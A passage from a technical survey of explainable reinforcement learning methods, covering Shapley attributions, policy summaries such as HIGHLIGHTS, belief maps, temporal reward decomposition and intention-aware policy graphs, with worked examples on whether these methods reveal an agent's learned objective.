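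In their example, a vehicle reaches a junction where a sign shows an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles. The vehicle follows the arrow if it can see it and otherwise turns at random. Seeing the arrow raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, whether or not the vehicle can see the distance, so the arrow's value for the action is 0.5 and the distance's is 0. But both roads lead to the destination and are equally long, so both values are 0 for the return. A saliency map of the policy would show only that the arrow affects the turn.

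The calculation needs a rule for how the agent would act if it could not see some feature. Beechey and colleagues prefer to average over the situations the agent actually encounters that match the features it can still see. On this vehicle's route, a right arrow always comes with 10 miles and a left arrow always comes with 2 miles. Either the arrow or the distance is enough to work out the turn, so this rule gives each 0.25, even if the vehicle never uses the distance.

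Under the same rule, if the coin and the end wall in CoinRun always came into view together, they would get equal credit, whichever one the network used. The alternative is to mix features from different situations, such as a coin from one frame with the scenery of another, so that a feature the policy never uses gets 0. Beechey and colleagues mostly avoid this because it can create situations that could never occur, where the policy's response is hard to interpret. But somebody who wants to know the agent's objective needs to see how it responds to a coin without a wall, and the way to make that response interpretable is to build the level and let the agent play it.

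Exact Shapley values are also hard to compute, because the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to estimate the values instead. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features, the estimates came close to the exact values. Training also converged in a version with 36 features, but that version has about 69 billion combinations, so nobody can compute the exact values to check the estimates. The estimates looked sensible in one example, where the agent's recent guesses influenced its next one, while a redundant early guess and the empty rows did not. Beechey and Şimşek have not yet tested the explanations on users.

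Each of these explanations covers a single state, and combining them is not straightforward. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's influence on an action, averaged over all the states the agent visits and weighted by how often it visits them, is always zero. This is because the values measure departures from the agent's average behavior, which cancel out over its whole experience.

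## Summaries of an agent's strategy

Someone deciding whether to use an agent usually wants to know how it behaves in general, which is hard to piece together from explanations of single moves. They could watch the agent for hours, but most of the footage would be uninformative. A policy summary is a small selection of clips or states meant to convey the agent's overall strategy. Septon and colleagues, who combined such clips with reward bars, describe the aim as choosing the states and actions that best describe the policy.

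What a viewer can learn about the agent's objective depends heavily on how the clips are chosen.

### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, start from the idea that a state is important if different actions there lead to very different outcomes. Their program lets the trained agent play and scores each state it reaches by the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

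$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$

The program keeps a list that holds a fixed number of clips. Once the list is full, a new state replaces the least important one only if it is more important. Each clip shows the moves before and after the important state, since a single frame is hard to understand without context. In the experiments, the program ran 50 games and kept five clips of 40 states each. After adding a state, it waited for 50 more states before considering another, so that clips would not overlap.

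Suppose the delivery robot's list has room for two clips, a fall costs 20 points, and the robot reaches these three states in order, far apart from each other:

| State | Best Q-value | Worst Q-value | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 8.1 | 2 | 6.1 |
| Top of the stairs | 5 | −20 | 25 |
| Edge of a loading dock | 6 | −20 | 26 |

The junction and the stairs fill the list. The loading dock then replaces the junction, which has the lowest score, so the finished summary shows the robot avoiding a fall at the stairs and at the loading dock.

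HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, Amir and Amir's variant, avoids this repetition by comparing a new state with the most similar one already on the list. The loading dock is most like the stairs and scores slightly higher, so it replaces the stairs, and the junction stays. The variant needs a measure of similarity between states, such as the distance between their lists of features.

Of the three states, the junction is the most useful for understanding the robot's objective. A robot looking for parcels and a robot looking for chargers both have reason to avoid falling down the stairs, so agents with different goals may act alike in the states with the highest stakes. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the related criticism that states with a large gap are not necessarily good states to aim for.

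Potential-based reward shaping changes neither the optimal policy nor the gap in the formula, so two agents that act alike get the same summary if their rewards differ only by such shaping.

A single very bad action can also inflate the gap between the best and worst actions. If a state's four Q-values are 10, 9, 9 and −20, its importance is 30, although three of the actions are almost equally good and no competent agent would choose the fourth. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness. A later version by Huber and colleagues uses the gap between the best and second-best actions, which is only 1 in this example.

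### Picking the better player

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three Ms. Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two agents at a time, chose one to play on their behalf, and earned a 10-cent bonus if they picked the better agent. The clips did not show the score. For comparison, participants also saw summaries made from the agent's first five clips of play or from five random clips.

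With HIGHLIGHTS, the odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high as with the opening clips and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. The opening clips were especially misleading in what should have been the easiest comparison, between the agents trained for 200 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir suspect that people were less likely to choose the best agent because it took more risks early in the game.

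In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips in all three comparisons. In the hardest comparison, between agents trained for 200 and 400 games, the variant with more diverse clips raised the odds of a correct choice to 4.2 times those with the basic version. Participants' confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. Amir and Amir suggest that people may have thought a short summary was enough because they didn't know what it left out.

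The experiments are good evidence that people can use these clips to tell a strong player from a weak one. They did not test whether people can tell what an agent is pursuing, because all three agents trained for the same goal, for different lengths of time.

### Critical states and interesting moments

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if its highest Q-value exceeds the mean for all actions by more than a set threshold. For the Q-values 10, 9, 9 and −20, the difference is 8. They also define critical states without Q-values, as states where the policy strongly favors a few actions. This definition is informative only if the agent acts fairly randomly when little is at stake, so they used a training method that encourages randomness.

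The user is meant to check the resulting list for mistakes. For example, a self-driving car might treat an empty crosswalk as a place where it must stop, or fail to treat a red light as one. DARPA paid for part of this work, and the user's task resembles the test operator's in the agency's call for proposals.

In a study with the game Pong, researchers constructed lists of an agent's critical states and actions, with at most one kind of mistake, and showed them to 72 people. A wrong action significantly reduced participants' trust in the agent, but a missing or extra critical state did not. This is a problem for the method, because it relies heavily on users noticing what is missing from a list.

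The main study used two driving policies with similar crash rates, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations. Sixty people saw ten critical states from each policy, a minute of each policy's driving, or random states. Only the people who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the weaker policy than from the better one (p = 0.001).

Huang and colleagues do not settle how to interpret a policy that performs well but has the wrong critical states, though they suspect it will fail somewhere outside its training conditions. That seems reasonable, but a sensible-looking list of critical states is only weak evidence that the agent has the intended goal. In the original CoinRun levels, for example, many of the agent's critical states would probably have been encounters with enemies and buzzsaws, which it handled well.

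Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe a program that picks out states the agent visits unusually often or rarely, and states where its choice of action varies a lot or hardly at all. The program also finds local maxima, which are states whose estimated value is at least as high as that of any possible next state, and the corresponding minima. Finally, it looks for likely paths from a minimum to a maximum, which show the agent moving from a difficult situation to a favorable one.

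Local maxima of the agent's value estimate come closest to a list of its goals, and Sequeira and Gervasio write that they may reflect preferences the agent has acquired. But the agent may not act on that estimate. In the CoinRun levels with a permeable wall, the agent always ran past the spot where the critic's estimate peaked, yet this method would probably have marked that spot as a favorable situation.

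Sequeira and Gervasio tested their summaries with Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across a river on floating logs to reach lily pads. One of their agents, called Fear-water, received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, while the others received 200. In 2,000 test games it never died in the river, but it also never completed the first level. It lost 3,604 lives to cars and 2,396 by running out of moves.

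In Sequeira and Gervasio's online study, summaries that showed only good or only bad moments gave people false expectations. Clips of frequent and infrequent situations conveyed the agents' general ability better, and short sequences from a minimum to a maximum gave an accurate picture of what they had learned to do. Sequeira and Gervasio wanted people to judge an agent's abilities and limitations, which they distinguish from conveying its goals. The two are hard to separate in a clip of the Fear-water agent, because a frog that stays on the road may be avoiding the water or may never have learned to use the logs.

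### Where two agents disagree

Separate summaries of two good agents can look alike, because both agents may rate the same states as important and act the same way in them. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) therefore search for states where the agents choose different actions. One agent plays, and at each state the program checks what the other would have done. When the actions differ, the program lets the second agent play for a few steps, records the result, and then goes back to the first agent's path. The agents then swap roles, because the agent that is playing determines which states come up.

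To rank the disagreements, the program rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1 and compares the states that the two agents have reached some steps after they split, $s_1$ and $s_2$:

$\text{importance} = |V(s_1) - V(s_2)|, \qquad V(s) = V_1(s) + V_2(s)$

Here $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two agents' own valuations. The score is high when both agents rate one outcome as good and the other as bad, which makes it useful for finding the better player.

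This measure of importance is much less suited to finding conflicting goals. Suppose a robot that wants parcels and another that wants chargers part at a junction. The first reaches a parcel, which it values at 1 and the second values at 0. The second reaches a charger, which it values at 1 and the first values at 0. The values for each outcome add up to 1, so the difference between the totals is 0. The importance is therefore 0, and the clip that best shows the difference between the robots' goals ranks last.

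In a Frogger study with 74 people, those who saw summaries of the agents' disagreements were significantly better at identifying the stronger agent in all three comparisons. A second study, with 45 people, came closer to testing whether people could recognize an agent's objective. Amitai and Amir trained three highway-driving agents on different rewards: one for speed and a clear lane ahead, one for distance from the nearest vehicles, and one for speed and staying in the rightmost lane. Participants judged which of two agents showed a given trait more strongly, and their answers were checked against the reward functions.

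Disagreement clips had a significant advantage in only one of the two comparisons, between the driver that kept its distance and the one that preferred the right lane. This advantage was mostly accidental, because the HIGHLIGHTS clips showed the distance-keeping driver only in the rightmost lane, so it seemed to prefer that lane. In the other comparison, the disagreement clips were misleading because they showed the clear-lane driver with no cars in its lane, where it drove fast and seemed less concerned about distance than it was. In both cases, the misleading clips came from situations where different motives could produce the same driving.

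### Examples chosen to teach an objective

A viewer might identify the motive more reliably from clips chosen for that purpose. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) choose clips this way for a simulated self-driving car in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*. The car's reward is a weighted sum of five features, which measure how close it is to another car, how much it accelerates, how far it departs from its initial speed, how much it turns and how far it is from its destination. The weights $\theta$ determine whether it speeds up to merge in front of another car or brakes and merges behind.

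In this setting, a human viewer does the inverse reinforcement learning. The program has a model of the viewer, who starts with some belief in each possible set of weights and updates it after each clip:

$P(\theta \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto P(\theta) \prod_i P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$

Here $\xi_i$ is the path the car takes in clip $i$. The program searches 21,216 traffic situations for the one that most increases the viewer's belief in the correct weights, adds a clip of it to the summary and repeats the search. It stops after ten clips, or earlier if no further clip would help.

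For example, suppose a viewer thinks the delivery robot's goal is equally likely to be the parcel or the end of the corridor. A clip with the parcel at the end of the corridor leaves the odds even, because the robot would take the same path for either goal. If another clip shows the robot stopping at a parcel halfway along, a viewer who reasons perfectly becomes certain that the goal is the parcel, so the program would choose that clip.

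A perfect reasoner needs only one clip of the car, because no other set of weights that the program considered produces exactly the same path. Real viewers can't compare paths that precisely, so Huang and colleagues also model viewers who compare them approximately. One model rules out a set of weights only if the best path under those weights clearly differs from the one on the screen. Another never rules out a set of weights but multiplies the viewer's belief in it by $e^{-\lambda d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the two paths and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance matters. If $\lambda d = 2$ for the end of the corridor, this factor is about 0.14, and the viewer's belief in the parcel rises from 0.5 to $1/(1+0.14)$, or about 0.88.

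After watching the clips, participants chose the car's path in new situations from four options. Of the approximate models, the one that ruled out only clearly different paths worked best. Its clips worked significantly better than the single clip for a perfect reasoner (p = 0.025), but not significantly better than clips of random situations (p = 0.23). Showing more clips did not in itself help.

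A likely reason is that people who had seen the car merge in front of another car but never behind tended to assume that it always merged in front. They did worse on the missing case than people who had seen neither maneuver. When the researchers also made the program cover every type of maneuver, its clips did beat random ones, though only narrowly (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

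In *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives*, a longer journal version of their earlier work, Huang, Held and colleagues (2019) propose a stronger model of the viewer and analyze what happens when the assumed model is wrong. They conclude that their original models do not fully capture how people extrapolate from a robot's behavior.

The method assumes that the correct weights are known. The car in the study is a planner that computes the best path for those weights, so its objective is whatever the researchers entered. With a trained network, the designer could enter the training reward, but the network may have learned a different objective. For the CoinRun agent, the program would pick a level with the coin away from the end and show the best path to the coin. Viewers would conclude that the agent's goal is the coin, although the real agent would run past it.

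### Viewers who don't infer a goal

People may also predict an agent's behavior without thinking about its goals, by assuming that it will do what it did in the most similar clip. Imitation learning is the machine version of this. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) tests what happens when a summary made for viewers who imitate is shown to viewers who infer a reward, or the reverse.

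Simulated viewers usually predicted the agent's moves much less accurately when the summary didn't match their method. In a grid where the reward depends on the color of each tile, simulated viewers who saw the summaries chosen for the human study predicted 63% and 91% of the agent's other moves when the summary matched their method. With mismatched summaries, they predicted 20% and 24%, about as good as guessing.

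Lage and colleagues then recruited 147 people, who saw a summary of either the grid agent or an agent that chooses drug treatments for simulated HIV patients. In the HIV task, 78% of participants described matching new cases to similar ones, and only one described inferring a goal. Participants predicted correctly 45% of the time with summaries made for imitators and 33% of the time with the other kind, compared with 25% for guessing.

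In the grid task, the type of summary did not affect how well people predicted the moves, but accuracy varied with how they reasoned. The 20 participants who described inferring a goal predicted 66% of the moves correctly, compared with 27% for the 11 who described imitation. People chose their own approach, so thinking about goals may not have caused the better predictions. Still, the result shows that some viewers can learn something useful about an agent's objective from a summary when the objective is simple.

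Other participants inferred the wrong kind of goal. One thought the agent was trying to reach the center of the screen, although the instructions had explained that it navigated only by tile color. A program that models viewers as choosing among possible color preferences for the agent cannot predict that mistake, because its list of possible goals does not include reaching the center.

### Summaries in words

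*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) replaces the clips with text. A program first translates everything the agent observes and does into plain sentences. The researchers then give a log of 50 episodes to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model since superseded by much stronger ones, and ask it to describe the agent's policy. They generate ten summaries and use a numerical measure of similarity in meaning to select one that is fairly typical but not too general.

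The test used seven agents in small grid worlds, including three in a room where the task is to find a key and unlock a door. Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched videos of the agents, wrote their own summaries and then judged the points in the generated summaries that they had not mentioned themselves. With half credit for partial matches, the generated summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and 82% of the generated points were correct. The claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls" was probably invented, since none of the students who judged it accepted it.

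In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the text summary to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips for understanding an agent's overall behavior. When participants had to match a summary to one of three videos, their accuracy was about the same with text and clips for all three agents, with no significant advantage for text. For one agent, participants who read the text were significantly more confident than those who watched the clips, but not significantly more accurate.

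Some participants liked the text because they thought it explained why the agent acted as it did. One summary does describe an agent "shifting focus to unlocking the door", but the language model could have taken this goal from the task description in its prompt or the agent's reward in the log, instead of inferring it from the behavior. The model did not simply repeat the task, however, since it described an agent that acted at random as unstructured. A harder test would be an agent that competently pursues something other than the stated task, but none of the seven agents was trained to do that.

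### Forks that never occur

If an agent has only played in mazes with red doors, no method of selecting clips from its recordings can show it choosing between a blue door and a red object. Even when such choices occur, they may be too rare to appear in the 50 games that HIGHLIGHTS runs.

A summary that ranks states by the agent's own values can omit a state where the agent's choice would help reveal its objective. Suppose an agent whose only objective is to reach the end of a level comes to a coin on a side platform. It values running on at 9 and climbing to the coin at 8.8, because the detour would only delay it. If these are the only two actions, the state's importance, which is the gap between the highest and lowest action values, is 0.2. When the same agent faces an enemy, it values jumping at 9 and running into the enemy at 0, so the importance is 9. The summary will be full of enemies,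 and it will leave out the clip in which the agent ignores the coin because the coin isn't part of the agent's objective.

Amir and Amir note a related problem: weak agents may not recognize the states that people consider important. They suggest combining the estimates of several agents. In this case, adding the Q-values of an agent trained with coins in random places would help, because they would assign a large loss to passing the coin by.

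Choosing the test environments would help more. An experimenter could list rival goals, such as the coin and the end of the level, and use the search from Huang and colleagues to find levels where these goals require different paths. The trained agent, rather than a planner, would then play those levels. A clip of the agent running past a coin would be evidence against the hypothesis that the coin is its goal. The experimenter could rank the clips by how far the rival goals' paths diverge, without relying on the agent's value estimates.

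The summary should also report how often the agent took each path, because viewers easily mistake a single example for a rule. A real clip of the CoinRun agent picking up a misplaced coin could mislead viewers unless they knew that the agent usually got such coins only when they were in its way.

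## Explanations by expected outcomes

Policy summaries show what an agent has done, but someone who watches a robot turn right may also want to know where the turn is meant to lead. Several methods address this by forecasting the states the agent will reach or the rewards it will collect. Saying that an agent "expects" an outcome means only that its learned estimates are based on that outcome, or that its past behavior makes it likely.

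In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) cite an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that about 70% of everyday explanations of behavior refer to what somebody intended. They want to explain agents in the same way, and they describe their explanations as showing the outcome an agent is trying to achieve. The method does forecast an outcome, but that outcome can differ from the one the agent is trying to achieve.

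### Two routes with the same value

Yau and colleagues start with a proof that an agent's Q-values do not contain its forecast of what will happen. In their example, an agent makes two moves, each either up or down. Only the second move earns a reward, which is an undiscounted 2 points if it repeats the first move and 1 point if it doesn't. Going up twice and going down twice both earn 2, so both opening moves have a Q-value of 2, and an observer who sees only the Q-values can't tell which route the agent will follow.

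They conclude that when a problem has several optimal policies, nobody can reliably recover an agent's expected route from its Q-values after training. This rules out, for instance, training a second model to predict an agent's future behavior from that of earlier agents with similar Q-values.

The proof does not support the stronger claim in their conclusion, that they "proved no post-hoc method could generate such explanations". An observer who can run the finished policy will see whether it goes up or down, and if the policy breaks the tie at random, there was no single route to recover. Someone with the full table of Q-values and the rules of the game can also work out what would follow each opening move. For example, after going up, the agent values up at 2 and down at 1, so it will go up again. The theorem also does not apply to problems with only one optimal policy, and it leaves open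 what an observer could find inside a network.

However, running the policy does not show how the agent formed its estimates. A Q-value may be based on experiences that no longer match what the agent does or how its environment responds, and Yau and colleagues want to expose such mismatches.

### A map of expected states

Their remedy is to keep a second record during training, which they call a belief map. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the map $H(s,a)$ is a table with one entry for every state-action pair in the problem. The entry is the number of times the agent expects to pass through that pair after taking $a$ in $s$, with later visits discounted. Whenever the algorithm updates a Q-value, it also updates the map:

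$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\big)$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else, $s'$ is the next state, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in $s'$. The update is the Q-learning rule with a count of visits in place of the reward.

Because the two rules match, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives back the Q-value:

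$\sum_{x,b} H(s,a)[x,b]\;R(x,b) = Q(s,a)$

where $x$ and $b$ run over all states and actions. For the delivery robot with a discount factor of 0.9, the finished map for turning right has three entries that aren't zero:

| State and action | Expected visits | Reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, turn right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First corridor square, go on | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Second corridor square, go on to parcel | 0.81 | 10 | 8.1 |

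The identity also holds partway through training. Suppose the robot has correct values for the corridor but still has zeros for turning right. With a learning rate of 0.5, one update raises the three entries to 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405. It also raises the Q-value to 4.05, which is $0.405 \times 10$.

Yau and colleagues prove this by induction. The identity holds initially if the map and the Q-values both start at zero, and each update preserves it. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. It does not apply to deep Q-networks, whose weights start at random values, although the maps in their experiments still looked sensible.

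The identity is a fairly weak check by itself. The moves at the junction and in the first corridor square earn no reward, so those two rows could hold any numbers without changing the total of 8.1. Those entries are informative because the algorithm learned them from the same experience as the Q-values.

### Blackjack

The belief map is most useful where it disagrees with what happens when the agent plays. Yau and colleagues studied two blackjack agents, one well trained and one trained on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. In their example, the player holds 7, the dealer shows 5, and the player takes another card. For each agent, they compared the belief map with a forward simulation, which continues the game from that position and counts the states reached.

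The weaker agent's map gave more weight to going bust, and Yau and colleagues say this forecast leads the agent to stick too early. A developer can see from the map that the agent's values rest on an exaggerated risk, whereas a simulation shows only how the agent plays and how the cards fall.

A disagreement between the map and the agent's actual behavior doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has learned something false. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the same starting point always led to the same run, but the map showed many possible future states. Yau and colleagues think this is because the agent saw only a coarse version of its position and speed, which made many different situations look identical to it.

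In a third task, a taxi had to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. At one point, the maps for its two best actions showed different but equally good routes, so the kind of tie used in the proof also occurred in a trained agent.

Yau and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits small problems best. Even the cart-and-pole task, whose state is described by only four measurements, required 162 bins. A table would also have no useful entry for a state that never came up in training, such as a CoinRun level with the coin in a new place.

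The belief map is also only a record kept beside the agent, so deleting it would not change the agent's moves. Some networks do contain a forecast that affects their actions. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans inside a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and showed that altering them changed its behavior. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced such plans to particular channels in the network. By editing the channels for box and agent movements, they made the agent take a different move of their choosing 88% of the time. The training reward subtracted 0.1 points per step, but the values in these channels do not reflect the length of a plan. The network tends to take short routes because they usually connect to the target first.

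### Expected outcomes that nobody wants

A blackjack player who holds 16 against a dealer's 7 should take another card, although 8 of the 13 card values would bust the hand. A perfect agent's belief map for that move would therefore put most of its final weight on going bust. The agent takes the card for the smaller chance of not going bust, because sticking is even worse.

Ward and colleagues give a similar example of a robot surgeon whose patient will certainly die without an operation and will probably die with one. The robot operates and the patient dies. Although death was the most likely outcome, their definition does not count it as intended, because the certainty of death without the operation gives the robot no reason to withhold it. If the patient were certain to survive without the operation, the robot would have no reason to operate.

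The formal version compares two numbers. Suppose the agent follows policy $\pi$ and could have followed $\hat\pi$ instead. It intended an outcome if

$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U \text{ with the outcome fixed as it would be under } \pi]$

where $U$ is the agent's utility, and if no smaller set of outcomes would also satisfy the inequality.

A motion sensor might turn on a light whenever the delivery robot enters the corridor. Turning right is worth 8.1 to the robot and turning left is worth 2. If the light were certain to come on either way, turning left would still be worth only 2, so the robot did not turn right to switch on the light. If the robot were certain to get the parcel's 8.1 points either way, turning left would be worth 10.1, which is more than 8.1, so the robot intended to get the parcel. Guaranteeing both the parcel and the light would also satisfy the inequality,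 but the parcel alone is enough, so the light does not count as intended.

A belief map that recorded the state of the light would forecast both the light and the parcel. Multiplying the map by the rewards removes the light, but this step uses the training reward, so an observer trying to find out whether the robot had learned to pursue something else would already be assuming that it hadn't.

An agent can expect and value an outcome without intending it. Ward and colleagues describe a recommendation system that earns utility when a user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which also counts as watching. The system can't influence whether this happens, so under their definition the system doesn't intend that outcome. An agent can intend the means to its goal, though. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get hold of the beans, because it would skip that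 step if the beans were certain to be there anyway.

### When the rewards should arrive

A forecast can also show when the agent will be rewarded. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) replace the single Q-value with a list of expected rewards, one for each of the next $N$ steps and a last entry for everything after that. Their method, temporal reward decomposition, splits the Q-value by time, whereas ordinary reward decomposition splits it by type of reward.

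In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down, which look much alike. The lists do not:

| Direction | Now | 1 step on | 2 steps on | 3 steps on | 4 steps on | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

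Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone goes down only because the coins come sooner that way. A reader can see this from the lists but not from the Q-values.

Towers and colleagues prove that the entries always add up to the Q-value. The Q-value doesn't determine the entries, however, since many lists have the same sum. When they trained a network only to get the sum right, it did not learn the correct list, so they gave each entry its own target. The target list is the reward the agent has just received, followed by the list for the best action in the next state, discounted once. If the delivery robot's list in the first corridor square is 0, 9, the target for turning right at the junction is 0, 0, 8.1.

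The method needs a network with more outputs, but developers can use an existing agent to train it. Towers and colleagues used trained agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man as teachers, each for a new agent with the longer output. The new agents scored about as well as their teachers (399 against 387 in Breakout, for example), and their Q-values were close to the teachers'. Training ran about 10% slower. The resulting lists explain the new agent rather than its teacher, and the two could still behave differently in unfamiliar situations even if they agree in familiar ones.

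In one Space Invaders frame, the list of expected rewards for the next 40 steps had peaks every 8 or 9 steps, which fits how often the agent can hit an alien. Training had clipped rewards to at most 1, so one could read the height of a peak as the probability of a reward at that step. The early peaks were tall and narrow, while the later ones were spread over several steps. A developer can check such a forecast closely by seeing whether the reward arrives at the predicted step.

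Comparing the lists for two actions comes closer to explaining a choice. In the submarine game Seaquest, the forecast for firing at once included a reward slightly earlier than the forecast for waiting did, and after that the two were the same. The comparison cancels rewards that the agent expects whatever it does, such as the sleeping viewer's. These are one kind of outcome that an agent expects and values but does not intend.

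But the list does not show what earns the reward. The viewer supplies the labels "a coin" and "a chest" for peaks at certain times. In CoinRun, the critic had learned to value the end wall, so such a forecast would probably have shown a peak as the agent neared the wall, with or without a coin. Towers and colleagues partly address this by computing a saliency map for each future reward. In Breakout, the map for the next step's reward was brightest on the ball, and the map for the reward 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the bricks. These maps suggest what each forecast depends on, but the usual difficulties of inferring an aim from a bright region still apply.

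### What happened last time

Both methods described so far require changes to training. Towers's doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (2025), describes a simpler method for an agent that has already been trained. A program stores recordings of the agent's past play. To explain a decision, it finds the most similar past situation and shows the user a video of what the agent did next.

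The method needs no reward function or expert descriptions of the game. It assumes that an agent acts similarly in similar situations, which Towers thinks should be true of an agent that has stopped learning. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary play, but it depends on how the program measures similarity, since two frames may look nearly identical but differ in the one object that matters.

Suppose the recordings come from the original CoinRun levels and a user asks about a level with the coin on a side platform. The closest match is probably a frame with similar ground and enemies. The video will show the agent running right and collecting a coin at the end, since every successful run in the recordings ends that way. Although the clip is genuine, it will give the user a wrong forecast and a wrong idea of the agent's goal.

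In a survey, users preferred the similar-situation videos and two related kinds of video to two older saliency-map methods 83.3% of the time. This does not show that the videos helped them understand the agent. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) later measured how accurately people could name an agent's goal from explanations that included such videos. Towers also notes that when people sort an agent's behavior by its goals, they impose those goals themselves, and the agent may not have learned them.

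### Desires named by an analyst

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) uses goals supplied by a person and tests them against the agent's behavior. The method needs only records of what the agent did and what happened next, not access to its network or reward function.

An analyst first describes each situation with a few readable facts. In the cooking game Overcooked, these include what the agent is holding, whether the soup is ready, and which move leads toward the nearest plate. A program then counts how often the agent takes each action in each situation and which situation follows. The result is a policy graph, a network of situations connected by observed probabilities.

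Next, the analyst names candidate desires. Each consists of a set of situations and an action that would fulfil the desire there. "Serve soup", for example, means interacting with the serving counter while holding soup. The strength of the intention to fulfil desire $d$ in situation $s$ is the probability that the agent will go on to do so:

$I_d(s) = \sum_{p} P(p)\; P(a_d \mid \text{last}(p))$

Here $p$ runs over the paths from $s$ to a situation where the agent could fulfil the desire, $\text{last}(p)$ is that situation, and $a_d$ is the action that fulfils the desire. If a cook carrying soup reaches the counter 90% of the time and serves the soup there 80% of the time, the intention is 0.72, ignoring any later attempts.

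The analyst also sets a threshold, such as 0.5, below which the program attributes no intention. With a low threshold, the program explains more of the agent's behavior but attributes more intentions that the agent doesn't fulfill. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure both effects. Their best example is an agent in a kitchen where the two cooks work in separate areas. With three candidate desires and a threshold of 0.5, the program attributed an intention 77% of the time, and the agent fulfilled those intentions with a probability of 91%.

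These figures show that the analyst's three desires predict the agent's behavior well. But an agent that chose its actions at random also scored highly for fulfilling the intentions attributed to it, because it occasionally wandered into a position where almost any sequence of moves would eventually fulfil a desire. In one kitchen, it spent less than 0.1% of its time in such positions, so the low share of explained behavior showed that it was not pursuing the desires. In those moments, however, the program attributed an intention to an agent that had none.

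The opposite error also occurs. In one run, an agent had two pots of soup ready and needed a plate, which only its partner could pass across the counter. The partner kept supplying onions instead. For about 80 steps, the program detected no intention because the agent was unlikely to serve anything soon. This measure would not distinguish an agent waiting for a plate from one with no interest in soup. It combines what the agent tends to do with how its surroundings respond, whereas intention in the ordinary sense does not depend on success. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recognize a version of this problem in people who buy lottery tickets to get rich, and suggest also looking at how much an action might raise the chance of fulfilling the intention.

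The unexplained stretches still help the analyst decide where to look. Later in the same run, the agent stood beside the serving counter with soup in hand and kept interacting with an onion on the counter in front of it. The agent had never been in that position in the recordings. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect it had learned to keep the counter clear so that plates could come through.

Naming the desires separately from the reward helps an analyst test whether an agent learned the intended goal. For CoinRun, the analyst could enter "get the coin" and "reach the end of the level" as competing candidates. Both would score about equally in the original levels, since the agent fulfilled them in the same runs, but "reach the end of the level" would score much higher in recordings with the coin moved. The analyst still has to think of both candidates, collect the right recordings, and describe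 the situations in a manageable number of facts. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say this last step is difficult for games with image input and would lose essential information in chess.

An experimenter also can't run Ward and colleagues' test on a policy graph alone, because the graph contains only the frequencies of what happened. To find out whether a cook works in order to get soup served, the experimenter would have to arrange for the soup to be served regardless of what the cook does, and watch whether the cook then does something else. The random agent would carry on as before. If a trained agent changed its behavior, that would be some evidence that getting soup served had been its reason for acting, unless the new arrangement had simply confused it.

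## Simpler models of a policy: trees, state machines and causal graphs

A policy graph records what an agent did, and the analyst supplies the goals. Other methods are meant to make the rule behind the actions readable. A developer can train a network in the usual way and then fit a simpler model, called a surrogate policy, that imitates it. Alternatively, the developer can train a readable model from the start, such as a small decision tree, and let it choose the actions.

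Unlike a recording of the agent's behavior, a readable rule also covers situations the agent has never met. If nothing in a tree depends on where the parcel is, a reader can work out without running a test that moving the parcel won't change the robot's route. If the tree is a surrogate for a network, however, this conclusion applies only to the tree, and the network may behave differently.

### From a network to a decision tree

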